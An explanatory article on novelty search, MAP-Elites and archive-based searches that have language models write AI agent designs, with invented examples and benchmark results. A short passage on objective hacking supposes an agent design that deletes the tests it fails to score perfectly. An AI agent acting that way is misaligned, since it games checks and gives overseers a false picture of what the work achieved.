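# Novelty, diversity and interestingness as selection criteria in archives of AI agent designs

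## What an archive of agent designs is and where diversity enters it

An AI agent is a language model surrounded by software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands, looking up earlier steps, or trying again after a mistake. Programmers usually write that software by hand, but some research systems now have a language model write it. These systems score each design on a benchmark and store the designs and their scores in an archive, from which the search continues. Besides the score, many of them also favor designs that differ from the others, that the search has neglected, or that a language model judges interesting. This idea predates language models and comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers found that a search that follows only the score can get stuck.

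*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as having two parts, the model's parameters and the software around the model. That software is the agent design, which many researchers call a scaffold or harness. It consists of prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that decides what happens when. A search over agent designs rewrites this software without training the model, so any improvement has to come from the design.

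The design can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of real software issues with an early design and 28.3% with a better one. Newer models seem to depend on the design less. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% in a bare design whose only tool is a command line, 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory. The simplest of these designs scored highest, so a more elaborate design is not necessarily better.

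### The search loop

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides the search for agent designs into a search space (the designs the search could write), a search algorithm, and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. A search can only find designs in its search space, so a system that rewrites only prompts will never find a new workflow. Hu and colleagues used a meta agent, a language-model agent that writes or modifies other agent designs. It wrote each design as program code, which in theory puts every possible design within reach.

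The loop itself is short enough that El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, fit it into ten lines of pseudocode. In a typical version:

1. The meta agent looks at some of the archive and proposes a new design, often by modifying a parent, meaning an archived design picked for that purpose.
2. The new design attempts a set of benchmark tasks, with the same fixed language model inside it as its rivals.
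3. The program stores the design with its score, or discards it.
4. The program picks the next parent, and the loop repeats.

Runs tend to be short because each new design needs its own round of tests. Hu and colleagues, for example, ran 25 iterations on a set of logic puzzles.

### Five designs

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a search has so far produced five coding agents. The case is invented.

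| Design | Parent | What changed | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | starting design with a command line | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| B | A | edits single lines instead of whole files | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| C | B | retries after an error | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| D | A | writes its own tests first, and often runs out of time | 1, 9, 10 | 3 |
| E | C | adds a very long list of rules to the prompt | 1, 2 | 2 |

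C is the best design and E is the latest. D scores badly but solves two tasks that no other design solves. Together, the five designs solve eight tasks, and C solves six of them. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) uses this gap between what a population solves collectively and what its best member solves to guide improvement.

Calling D "different" requires a behavior descriptor, the set of features used to judge how alike two designs are. Suppose the descriptor is the set of tasks a design solves, and the distance between two designs is the number of tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. A, B and C are then each one task away from their nearest neighbor, E is two away, and D is three away. D is the most novel design, as one would hope, but E ranks second even though it is broken, because failing nearly every task is also unusual.

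El and colleagues ran into the same effect with real agents. They described each agent by its results on every training question and compared the agents pairwise. On their similarity measure, strong agents looked alike and agents that failed consistently looked unlike everything else. (A plain count of disagreements gave similar trends.)

A different descriptor changes the ranking. By prompt length, E is the outlier and D is unremarkable. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a real system that writes programs to determine what a learning agent observes and what earns it a reward. The system sorts these programs by the number of observed quantities and the size of the reward code. The paper calls these measures "behavioral descriptors", but both describe the program's structure, so two programs that produce the same behavior could count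 as different kinds.

### Four places where diversity can act

The loop gives a diversity criterion four openings, and a system can use one while ignoring the rest.

The earliest point where diversity can enter is admission. If a child must beat its parent to get into the archive, D and E never enter. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similarly strict rule, which keeps a candidate only when measured results justify the change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is more lenient and admits any agent that runs and can still edit code. In the system by Hu and colleagues, the meta agent checks for novelty even before the test, reviewing its own draft twice to make sure the idea is new.

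A retention rule then decides which designs stay in the archive. Keeping the three highest scores would leave A, B and C, which are close relatives. Another policy divides the designs into niches, regions defined by the descriptor, and keeps only the elite, the best design in each. If one niche holds the designs that solve something beyond task 6 and the other holds the rest, C and D survive. Such a rule selects more strongly when more designs compete in each niche. The reinforcement-learning system above tested 30 candidates per run and typically filled 15 to 20 cells, an average of at most two candidates per filled cell. A grid that sparse preserves variety but does little to select for quality. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) instead keeps every design it evaluates, including the dominated ones, so that later proposals can return to them. Storing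 the code takes little space, whereas the number of further attempts is limited.

The choice of parent determines how those attempts are distributed. If the program draws parents uniformly from the five designs, each has a 20% chance. If it draws in proportion to score, C has a 30% chance, D 15% and E 10%. Suppose the program first divides each score by one plus the number of children the design already has. A has two children, B and C have one each, and D and E have none. C and D then each have about a 25% chance, and E has 17%. *Hyperagents* (2026) uses a rule of this general type and calls the correction a "novelty bonus". The bonus is based on the number of children and involves no comparison between designs, so it rewards a design for having been neglected rather than for being new.

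Last, diversity can enter through the designs that the proposing model sees. A model that modifies C with D's code in view might borrow D's test-writing idea, and D would then have shaped the search without ever serving as a parent. El and colleagues isolated this factor by showing their meta agent all previous designs, only the seven it started with, or the seven best so far. On held-out questions from four benchmarks, the resulting agents averaged 52.2, 55.9 and 55.2 points, respectively. Showing all previous designs did worst, which is evidence against the assumption that seeing more of the archive must help. Three runs per setting are too few to rank the other two.

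A system can be lenient at one of these points and strict at another, so we learn little about it from knowing only that it keeps an archive. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, store every design they score. They promote a child only if its gains over its parent outweigh its losses and the losses stay under a set tolerance, and they re-test it before it can steer the search, because one lucky run can look like progress. Design D, which gained two tasks on its parent and lost three, would be stored but not promoted.

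### Best, latest, or any

Consider what happens next under three simple rules for choosing a parent.

A search that always modifies the best design builds on C's strengths but abandons D, so it would have to reinvent test-writing to solve tasks 9 and 10. If reaching a much better agent requires building on D, the problem has a property called deception, meaning that following the score leads away from the best solution. C's one-task lead over B may also be luck, and a repeat of the test might reverse it, but every attempt starts from C until a new design scores higher. *Organon* (2026), a system in which an AI agent searches for better programs and adjusts the search rules as it goes, repeatedly produced redundant attempts when it concentrated on a few top parents. In one run the agent responded by cutting a parent's weight for each child it had, finished or in progress, and by giving 15%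 of selections to programs outside the top four.

Always modifying the latest design means working on E. This rule needs almost no archive, and it can continue through a run of low-scoring designs because it doesn't require a high score at each step. But it cannot return to an earlier design. The search has lost C's ability to solve six tasks unless a later edit undoes the damage from E's long prompt, and it had already lost D's ability to solve tasks 9 and 10.

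A search that can return to any stored design loses neither, but it wastes attempts. Under uniform choice, four attempts in five start from something worse than C. Some of those weak designs will be stepping stones, which may score poorly themselves but lead to better designs later. Others will be junk, and nobody can tell which are which until someone has built on them. *Organon* gives an example of junk from a programming-contest problem, where the agent spent 15% of its selections on repairing programs that scored zero, reduced that to 8%, and abandoned the effort after it had yielded a single program.

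Most designers combine uniform and performance-based selection of parents. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) draws a parent uniformly with a fixed probability and otherwise follows a rule based on performance. Two methods can differ only in their parent rule. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026), two of the searches share an archive format and a proposing model, but one edits the last committed design while the other redraws from the archive.

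The best direct comparison of the three rules for choosing a parent is Zhang and colleagues' work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. The initial agent solved 20.0% of a sample of software tasks. That score rose to 50.0% when any stored agent could become a parent, 39.7% when only the best could, and 23.0% when only the latest could.

### The two benchmarks

Those figures come from SWE-bench Verified, one of two coding benchmarks that recur in this literature. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent gets a code repository and the text of a real GitHub issue, and must write a fix. The agent does not see the tests used to check its fix. Some of these tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, while the rest already pass and must keep passing. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 candidate tasks from 12 Python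 projects.

Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes Polyglot as a set of 225 of the hardest C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust exercises from Exercism, a site that teaches programming. Unit tests score the solutions, and in the standard version a model that fails can see the test results and try once more.

Scores from 2025 on either benchmark no longer show what agents can do. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 was solving 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified in the bare command-line design, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models. The scores are still useful for comparing which search rule found the better design, because the model and tasks are held constant. Researchers still use the benchmarks to compare methods. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tests designs built around Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from each.

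### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This has partly happened to SWE-bench Verified. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, often tests that reject correct fixes. Every leading model they probed could also reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

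Contamination harms a search over agent designs less than it harms a ranking of models, because every candidate design uses the same model and therefore the same memorized data. The search could still end up selecting whichever design is best at getting the model to reproduce memorized fixes.

Objective hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without solving the intended problem. Suppose the table included a design F that deletes any test it fails. If it can access the tests, F scores ten out of ten, passes the strictest admission rule, and becomes the design most likely to be chosen as a parent. Diversity measures can be gamed too, by renaming variables when unusual code is rewarded or by producing more designs like E when unusual results are rewarded.

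Researchers can test whether a diversity criterion helped with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. The Darwin Gödel Machine figures above come from ablations. These experiments need repetition because chance affects what the meta agent proposes, how each agent performs in a given evaluation, and which early designs shape later ones. Repetition is expensive and often missing. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, the full system and one ablation had three independent runs each, and every other variant had one.

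So a higher final score alone does not establish much, and neither does the word "novelty" in a paper's description of its method. The important questions for each system are what its criterion measures and which designs survive because of it.

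## Novelty search: rewarding robots for behaving differently

Novelty search ignores how well candidates score on the task and selects them only for being different. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* and tested it on simulated robots in mazes. The robots ran on small neural networks rather than language models, but Group-Evolving Agents, a recent system that searches for coding agents, uses the same novelty score.

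### Why a score can mislead

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. It normally judges candidates by their fitness, a number that measures how close they are to the goal. This measure can be deceptive in a maze. A robot at the end of a blind alley may be a few steps from the exit with a wall in between, and every route out of the alley first lowers its fitness by taking it farther from the exit.

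Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define a deceptive problem loosely, as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable time, so nobody can be sure a problem qualifies without trying it. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a tube that grips harder when its wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers further in, which any measure of progress would count as a setback.

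The pushed-in fingers are a stepping stone that looks nothing like the goal. Learning to walk is a less artificial example. A two-legged robot that swings its legs rhythmically but topples over at once has found something useful, yet a robot that lunges forward and falls farther away gets the higher fitness. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful fitness is as a guide to reaching it. Programmers can set a series of graded tasks instead, but only if they already know the stepping stones.

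On the website Picbreeder, visitors breed pictures without a set target. A visitor sees 15 images, picks the appealing ones, gets a new generation of variants, and can publish the result for others to continue. Users arrived at a picture of a skull after 74 generations, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013). The pair's earlier study, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had made such pictures the explicit target of an automated search with the same algorithm. It failed to produce the skull in all twenty attempts of 30,000 generations each.

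The comparison favors Picbreeder's users, who would have been happy with any attractive picture, while the automated search had to match one particular picture that the researchers picked afterwards. The result suggests that likeness to a skull is a poor guide to which earlier pictures lead to one, but it doesn't show that undirected search is a good way to get a skull.

Lehman and Stanley proposed rewarding novelty when nobody can name the right stepping stones in advance. The search treats any behavior unlike the earlier ones as a possible stepping stone and lets the robot that produced it have offspring. Once the robots have hit the nearest walls in every available way, they can only do something new by getting past them.

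Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search need not wander forever, because many different controllers produce the same behavior. The number of possible neural networks is unlimited, but a robot in a closed maze can stop in only a limited number of places. Their evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, also starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over time, so simple behaviors tend to come before complicated ones.

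### The novelty score

The method needs a behavior descriptor, and in the maze experiments this is simply the point where the robot stands when time runs out. The novelty score ρ of a robot x is the mean distance from its end point to the k nearest others:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbor, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of robots that were novel when they appeared. Without the archive, the search could leave a region and later reward robots for returning to it.

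In an example with k = 2, three earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0), all in the same dead end. The goal is at (8, 6), behind a wall. Robot X now stops at (4, 3) and robot Y at (0, 12). X is 5 units from the goal and Y is 10, so a search that rewards closeness to the goal ranks X higher. X's two nearest neighbors among the earlier robots are 3 and 4 units away, which gives it a novelty score of 3.5. Y's are 9 and 12 units away, which gives it a score of 10.5, so novelty search ranks Y higher.

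If the next two robots stop at (0, 11) and (0, 13), Y's nearest neighbors are each one unit away, and its score drops from 10.5 to 1 although Y has not changed. A high novelty score is temporary in this way, unlike a high fitness score.

The 2008 paper uses plain distance, while the 2011 paper uses squared distance. With squared distance, X scores 12.5 and Y scores 112.5, so Y's score is nine times X's instead of three times.

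In the real experiments, k was 15 and the population was 250. A robot entered the archive if its score passed a threshold, which started at 3.0. The threshold fell by 5% if no robot entered in 2,500 evaluations, and rose by 20% if more than four did. When Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, the search still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs. However, *BR-NS* (2021), which proposes a version with no archive, warns that a badly chosen limit makes the search cycle through behaviors it has already visited.

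### The maze experiments

Both papers report the same main experiment. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal, and it had 400 time steps to move. It solved a maze if it stopped within five units of the goal. The medium maze had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to travel well away from the goal before it could approach it.

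Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with identical settings under three rewards: novelty, closeness to the goal, and a random number. They tested each reward 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Reward | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, mean evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved | Hard maze, mean evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 (solved runs) |
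| Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | not reported |
| Random number | 21 | not reported | 4 | not reported |

In the hard maze, scoring robots by their closeness to the goal worked no better than giving them random scores. In the novelty runs, the robots could sense the goal's direction, and the program checked each robot against the goal to know when to stop, but the goal had no influence on which robots reproduced. Results also varied widely. In the medium maze, the standard deviation under novelty search (20,447 evaluations) was larger than the mean.

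Later reruns also found that rewarding novelty works better than rewarding closeness to the goal. Using a different implementation of NEAT, Woolley and Stanley solved the hard maze in 33,320 evaluations on average when they rewarded novelty, but in 4 of 30 runs when they rewarded closeness to the goal. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) replaced NEAT with a simpler algorithm and a network of fixed size. Rewarding novelty then solved the hard maze in only 23 of 50 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in none. Novelty still did better with this setup, but it was much less reliable than in the original experiment, where it almost always succeeded.

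Herel and colleagues also found a simpler reward that did better. They scattered tokens over the maze at random and gave credit only to the first robot to reach each one. With this reward, robots solved the hard maze in 35 of 50 runs. The method needs no archive or neighbor calculation, but it still rewards robots for going where no other robot has been.

Mazes suit novelty search unusually well, so Lehman and Stanley also tried it on a simulated two-legged robot. The descriptor was the robot's position at each second of a 15-second trial. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average, and those from a search that rewarded distance walked 2.88 meters. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 meters, compared with 6.8 meters for the best from the distance search. Four in five novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40% of the distance runs settled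 on robots that took fewer than four steps.

### Why novelty favors extremes

Lehman and Stanley then removed two walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could leave it and cross the empty space outside. In this open maze, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The formula explains the collapse. If earlier robots stopped at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 along a line, and k = 2, a robot in the middle has a neighbor one unit away on each side and scores 1. The robot at 10 has neighbors on one side only, one and two units away, and scores 1.5. A newcomer at 12 scores 2.5. If each newcomer joins the archive, the next three, at 14, 16 and 18, each score 3.

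A robot outside the maze can keep earning rewards with hardly any skill, because there is always somewhere farther to go and setting off at a slightly different angle is enough to end somewhere new. In a closed maze, the outer wall prevents this, and the remaining unvisited places are hard to reach. Learning to steer around obstacles then becomes the easiest way to end somewhere new.

Novelty search rewards robots for stopping in gaps inside the explored region as well as beyond its edges. If earlier robots had stopped at positions 0 to 4 and 10 to 14, a new robot stopping at 7 would score 3, while one stopping at 16 would score only 2.5. As the gaps fill up, though, robots can still find unlimited new space outside an open maze.

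The choice of descriptor determines whether a search over agent designs has this problem. In the invented table of five coding agents, the set of solved tasks is a closed space, since two designs can differ on at most ten tasks. Prompt length is an open space, so a search that rewarded unusual prompt lengths could produce novel designs indefinitely by writing longer prompts.

### Minimal criteria

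One remedy is to use minimal criteria, basic requirements that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes Lehman and Stanley's version, in which a candidate that fails the requirement gets a novelty score of zero. In the open maze, the requirement could be that the robot stops inside the original boundary. A robot that stopped outside would then score zero, however distant its neighbors.

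The minimal criterion is modeled on biology, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce for their line to continue. It excludes some candidates and leaves the rest to compete on novelty, with no extra credit for quality. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar requirement, admitting any agent that runs and can still edit code.

Kistemaker and Whiteson report that minimal criteria can speed up novelty search by using knowledge of the task to shrink the behavior space. However, that knowledge can be wrong. If no early candidate meets the requirement, every candidate scores zero and selection is random until one does. A strict requirement can also discard stepping stones, as selection for fitness does. If a walking robot had to stay upright for five seconds, the search would discard every robot that fell sooner, including those with a promising leg swing.

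### Is it only random search?

*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that even in a closed behavior space, novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random search over that space. Behaviors score lower in crowded regions than in empty ones, which tends to spread the points evenly. If that is right, the search is no more likely to reach the goal early than any other spot, and in a very large behavior space nearly all its effort will go elsewhere.

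Despite this limit, sampling behaviors uniformly is useful. A program can't draw behaviors at random the way it can draw neural networks, because nobody knows which behavior a network produces until a robot has run it. The benefit was large in the hard maze, where novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the random-number runs succeeded in 4 of 40.

In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) asked what happens after the search has reached every part of a bounded space and nothing strictly new is left to find. They ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on a toy function, the hard maze, and a robot arm that pushes a ball. To test what the surviving candidates could still produce, they generated 1,000 or 5,000 mutated offspring from each one and measured how much of the behavior space the offspring covered, and how evenly. Both measures rose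 and then stayed high.

Their explanation is that a candidate's novelty score changes as the population changes. If a candidate's offspring all behave much as it does, that behavior soon becomes common and the candidate's score falls. A candidate whose offspring vary widely keeps producing some whose behavior is rare at the time. Novelty search therefore keeps selecting candidates whose behavior changes easily under mutation. That should help if the task changes, but varied offspring are not necessarily good ones.

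### The choice of descriptor

A more serious objection concerns the descriptor. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the exploration, the diversity and the final result all depend on what the experimenter believes to be important. Doncieux and colleagues give the direction the robot faces at the end as an example of a bad descriptor. With that descriptor, a robot could produce every possible behavior by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

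Kistemaker and Whiteson measured the damage on an artificial problem. Each candidate consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, and the task was to get one particular point into the far corner. The other three points had no effect on success.

- With all four points in the descriptor, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million evaluations.
- With only the relevant point, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average.
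- The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal. When the descriptor treated mirror-image positions as the same behavior, the average fell to 27,427.
- When the descriptor folded the grid along the other diagonal, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

The last two descriptors are equally small, so size alone can't explain the difference. Folding along the wrong diagonal merges positions near the goal with positions near the start, so once the search has reached one of them, the other no longer counts as novel. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that a descriptor should merge candidates whose descendants have similar prospects. But calculating those prospects would require already having solved the problem. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that finding a good descriptor may in general be as hard as the original task.

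Lehman and Stanley's own tests look more encouraging. Recording the robot's position 200 times instead of once, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers, did no significant harm in the hard maze. Fairly coarse descriptors did no significant harm either. Even when the descriptor recorded only which of 16 large squares the robot ended in, novelty search solved the maze, after about 117,000 evaluations on average. It did much worse when the descriptor was the distance to the goal, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats all points at the same distance from the goal as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of a wall.

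Kistemaker and Whiteson have a less encouraging explanation for the 400 numbers. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions correlate strongly with its end point, so recording them adds little new information. In the medium maze, the correlation is weaker, and the end point alone worked better than eight positions along the route. In a third, star-shaped maze, the correlation was also fairly low, but eight positions worked much better than one, and Kistemaker and Whiteson could only guess why.

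A later study of robot swarms, *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023), shows how badly novelty search can do with an off-the-shelf descriptor. With hand-made features, novelty search found 18% to 32% more distinct group behaviors than random sampling, depending on how the researchers clustered the results. When they instead used features from ResNet18, an image-recognition network with no training on swarms, random sampling beat novelty search every time.

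### Bringing fitness back

When rewarding novelty alone fails to guide the search in large spaces, an obvious response is to reward fitness as well. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) shows that the usual ways of combining the two can lose the stepping stones that novelty search found. In the paper's example, the search must delete one of four candidates, each with a one-number descriptor.

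| Candidate | Behavior | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 11 |
| R | 11 | 10 |
| S | 21 | 0 |

With k = 2 and equal weight on novelty and fitness, the search deletes R, which is nearly a copy of Q. If S moves outward by one step, from 21 to 22, R gains a little novelty, P becomes less novel relative to S, and the search deletes P instead. The search then loses its only candidate at the opposite end of the space from S, and the widest distance between two survivors is 12 instead of 21. Two other popular ways of combining novelty and fitness have the same problem.

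Meyerson and Miikkulainen's alternative, behavior domination, compares candidates in pairs. The effect of x on y is

e(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) − d(x, y)

where f is the fitness and d is the distance between the two behaviors. If the result is zero or more, x dominates y. In other words, a fitter candidate can push out a weaker one only if its lead in fitness is at least as large as the difference in behavior. MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each region of the behavior space, also fits this framework.

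In the example, Q dominates both R, since 11 − 10 − 1 = 0, and P, since 11 − 0 − 10 = 1. The rule therefore does not guarantee that P survives, but whether Q dominates P does not depend on where S is. It does depend on the units. If distance counted double, Q would no longer dominate P, so someone has to decide how much fitness a given difference in behavior is worth.

Meyerson and Miikkulainen report that an algorithm built on this rule beat existing methods in domains with useful stepping stones, and that it kept its advantage as the problems grew. But they assume that the most likely stepping stones are local peaks of fitness. The toppling robot with the rhythmic legs may not be one, and a slightly fitter robot with similar behavior could still replace it.

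### Letting people choose

Woolley and Stanley let a person choose the stepping stones and made fitness-based search optional. Their program showed a user 12 robots at a time, each as a trail through the maze. The user picked the promising ones, then chose an ordinary new generation, a burst of novelty search starting from those robots, or a conventional search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms solved each maze five times.

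In the hard maze they needed 7,481 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone. A run took under seven minutes and about 32 choices, of which 59% were requests for more novelty and 12% for the conventional search.

People can see the way through a maze but the automated searches could not, so Woolley and Stanley added a search that rewarded robots for passing hidden waypoints along the correct route. It still needed 26,954 evaluations, more than three times as many as the human-guided runs. They infer that the users noticed more than the route, such as a smooth path or a needless loop that would cause trouble later. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate what the users were responding to. Woolley and Stanley expect similar gains with walking robots, where a person can spot a promising leg swing in a robot that falls over, but they tested only mazes.

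## MAP-Elites: keeping the best design of each kind

MAP-Elites also selects for fitness, but it compares a design only with others of the same kind. Its archive is a grid, and each cell stores the best design found so far with a particular combination of features. A search for fast robots might return the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short, light one, and so on, instead of only the fastest robot overall. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, present MAP-Elites as a way to see how good a design of each kind can be. It belongs to quality-diversity, a family of methods for finding many different designs that are each good of their kind.

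Lehman and Stanley had already combined novelty search with local competition, in which each creature competes on performance with its 15 nearest neighbors. MAP-Elites replaces the neighbors with fixed cells. The program needs no novelty score because it only has to look up which design is in the cell.

### The algorithm

The user chooses a score and a few features to serve as the behavior descriptor, then divides each feature's range into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, or niche, and the design stored there is its elite. The rest is a short loop:

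1. The program generates some random designs, tests them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random, with equal chances for all, and makes an altered copy of the elite in it.
3. It tests the copy to find out its score and its features.
4. If the matching cell is empty, the copy moves in. If not, the copy replaces the occupant only by scoring higher, and the program discards the loser.
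5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

A copy often lands in a different cell from its parent. It is usually impossible to design directly for a chosen cell, because features such as energy use are only known once the design runs. Some cells may stay empty because no possible design fits them.

### Six agents on a small grid

Suppose each agent gets 100 questions and may decline to answer. The score is the number of correct answers. One axis of the grid is the average number of model calls per question, and the other is the share of questions declined. An invented search produces six designs in this order:

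| Design | Calls per question | Declined | Correct | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0% | 52 | enters an empty cell |
| H | 5 | 4% | 68 | enters an empty cell |
| J | 6 | 2% | 74 | replaces H |
| K | 12 | 85% | 9 | enters an empty cell |
| L | 7 | 5% | 73 | discarded, because J scores higher |
| M | 2 | 20% | 60 | enters an empty cell |

The archive now looks like this:

| | Declines under 10% | Declines 10–50% | Declines over 50% |
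|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 calls | G (52) | M (60) | empty |
| 3–9 calls | J (74) | empty | empty |
| 10 or more calls | empty | empty | K (9) |

L is the second-best of the six designs, but the algorithm discarded it because J got one more question right. L may well solve questions that J cannot, but neither axis measures which questions a design solves. J's lead could also be luck, and since the basic algorithm never retests an elite, a design with a lucky score can keep its cell for the rest of the run.

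K answers only 15 questions and gets six of them wrong. It stays in the archive because no other design both makes so many calls and declines so many questions. K and J each have a 25% chance of being the next parent, while H and L have none. Mouret and Clune tried favoring some cells when choosing parents, such as those next to empty cells, but in preliminary experiments this did no better than equal chances.

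The usual measure of success in this field makes K look better than it is. Lim, Grillotti and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism*, define the QD-score as the sum of the scores of all the elites:

QD-score = f(elite₁) + f(elite₂) + … + f(eliteₙ)

The total here is 52 + 60 + 74 + 9 = 195. Replacing H with J, a real improvement in a crowded cell, raised it by 6. Admitting K, a very poor design, to an empty cell raised it by 9, so K added more by this measure than J did.

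### The robot that walked on its elbows

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot a set of gaits to try if it was damaged. The descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground. Each of the six shares could take five values from 0 to 1, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The score was walking speed. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks of computing, the grid held roughly 13,000 gaits. When the researchers damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg, it tried promising gaits from the grid and typically took about a minute to find one that worked.

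In one of the cells, all six feet touch the ground 0% of the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that the team thought this cell impossible to fill. The search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. (The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had turned over.)

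The team wanted gaits that used the legs in different proportions and had not planned for walking on elbows. But the grid has a cell for every combination of intervals, including the lowest on every axis, and the first design to land in that cell stays there until a faster one replaces it. Most cells in a grid with many axes are also at an extreme on at least one axis. Here 95% are, because only 3⁶ = 729 of the 15,625 cells avoid the lowest and highest intervals for all six legs.

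The same is true of agents. K sits in a corner of the small grid. If the grid had a row for zero calls, a program that declined every question without calling a model would occupy the corner of that row and score zero.

An extreme design can be useful, as the elbow gait might be to a robot with broken feet, or it can be an artifact of the simulation. Mouret and Clune also evolved simulated soft robots, on a grid whose axes were body size and the share of stiff material. One narrow column of very small bodies scored surprisingly well because it contained upright sheets, one block thick, that moved fast by exploiting a quirk in the simulator. Mouret and Clune see this as an advantage of the method, since the anomaly was visible in every map and an ordinary search might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal it. Someone still has to inspect the map, because the algorithm keeps designs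 that exploit a quirk just as it keeps other high-scoring designs.

The robot experiment also had far more competition within each cell than a search over agents usually has. It ran forty million trials over 15,625 cells, an average of 2,560 per cell. If a search tested 25 agent designs, as Hu and colleagues' did on logic puzzles, even the nine-cell grid above would average fewer than three designs per cell. An elite like K may therefore be the only design that ever landed in its cell, while an elite in the robot's grid had usually beaten many others. Drawing parents equally from all cells helps in a long run, because many of K's offspring will land near K and compete with it, but a short run ends before this can happen.

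### Ancestors from distant cells

Keeping weak designs makes sense if they lead to good ones elsewhere in the grid. Mouret and Clune looked for cases of this in small neural networks that had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. Their grid had 512 × 512 cells, and its axes were a network's total connection cost and its modularity, meaning how far it divides into separate parts.

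Most elites had a parent from the same region of the grid, and none in the sample had a parent more than halfway across the grid. However, many high-scoring elites had a parent some distance away rather than in a neighboring cell. The researchers traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen elites. All four lineages began with the same random network and took long routes through many regions.

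So good networks did descend from networks of quite different kinds, as the idea of stepping stones predicts. But four family histories can't show that the detours were necessary. A stronger test is to run a separate search for each cell and see whether it does worse than MAP-Elites. According to Mouret and Clune, Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2015 on a different problem, and MAP-Elites produced better designs for each cell.

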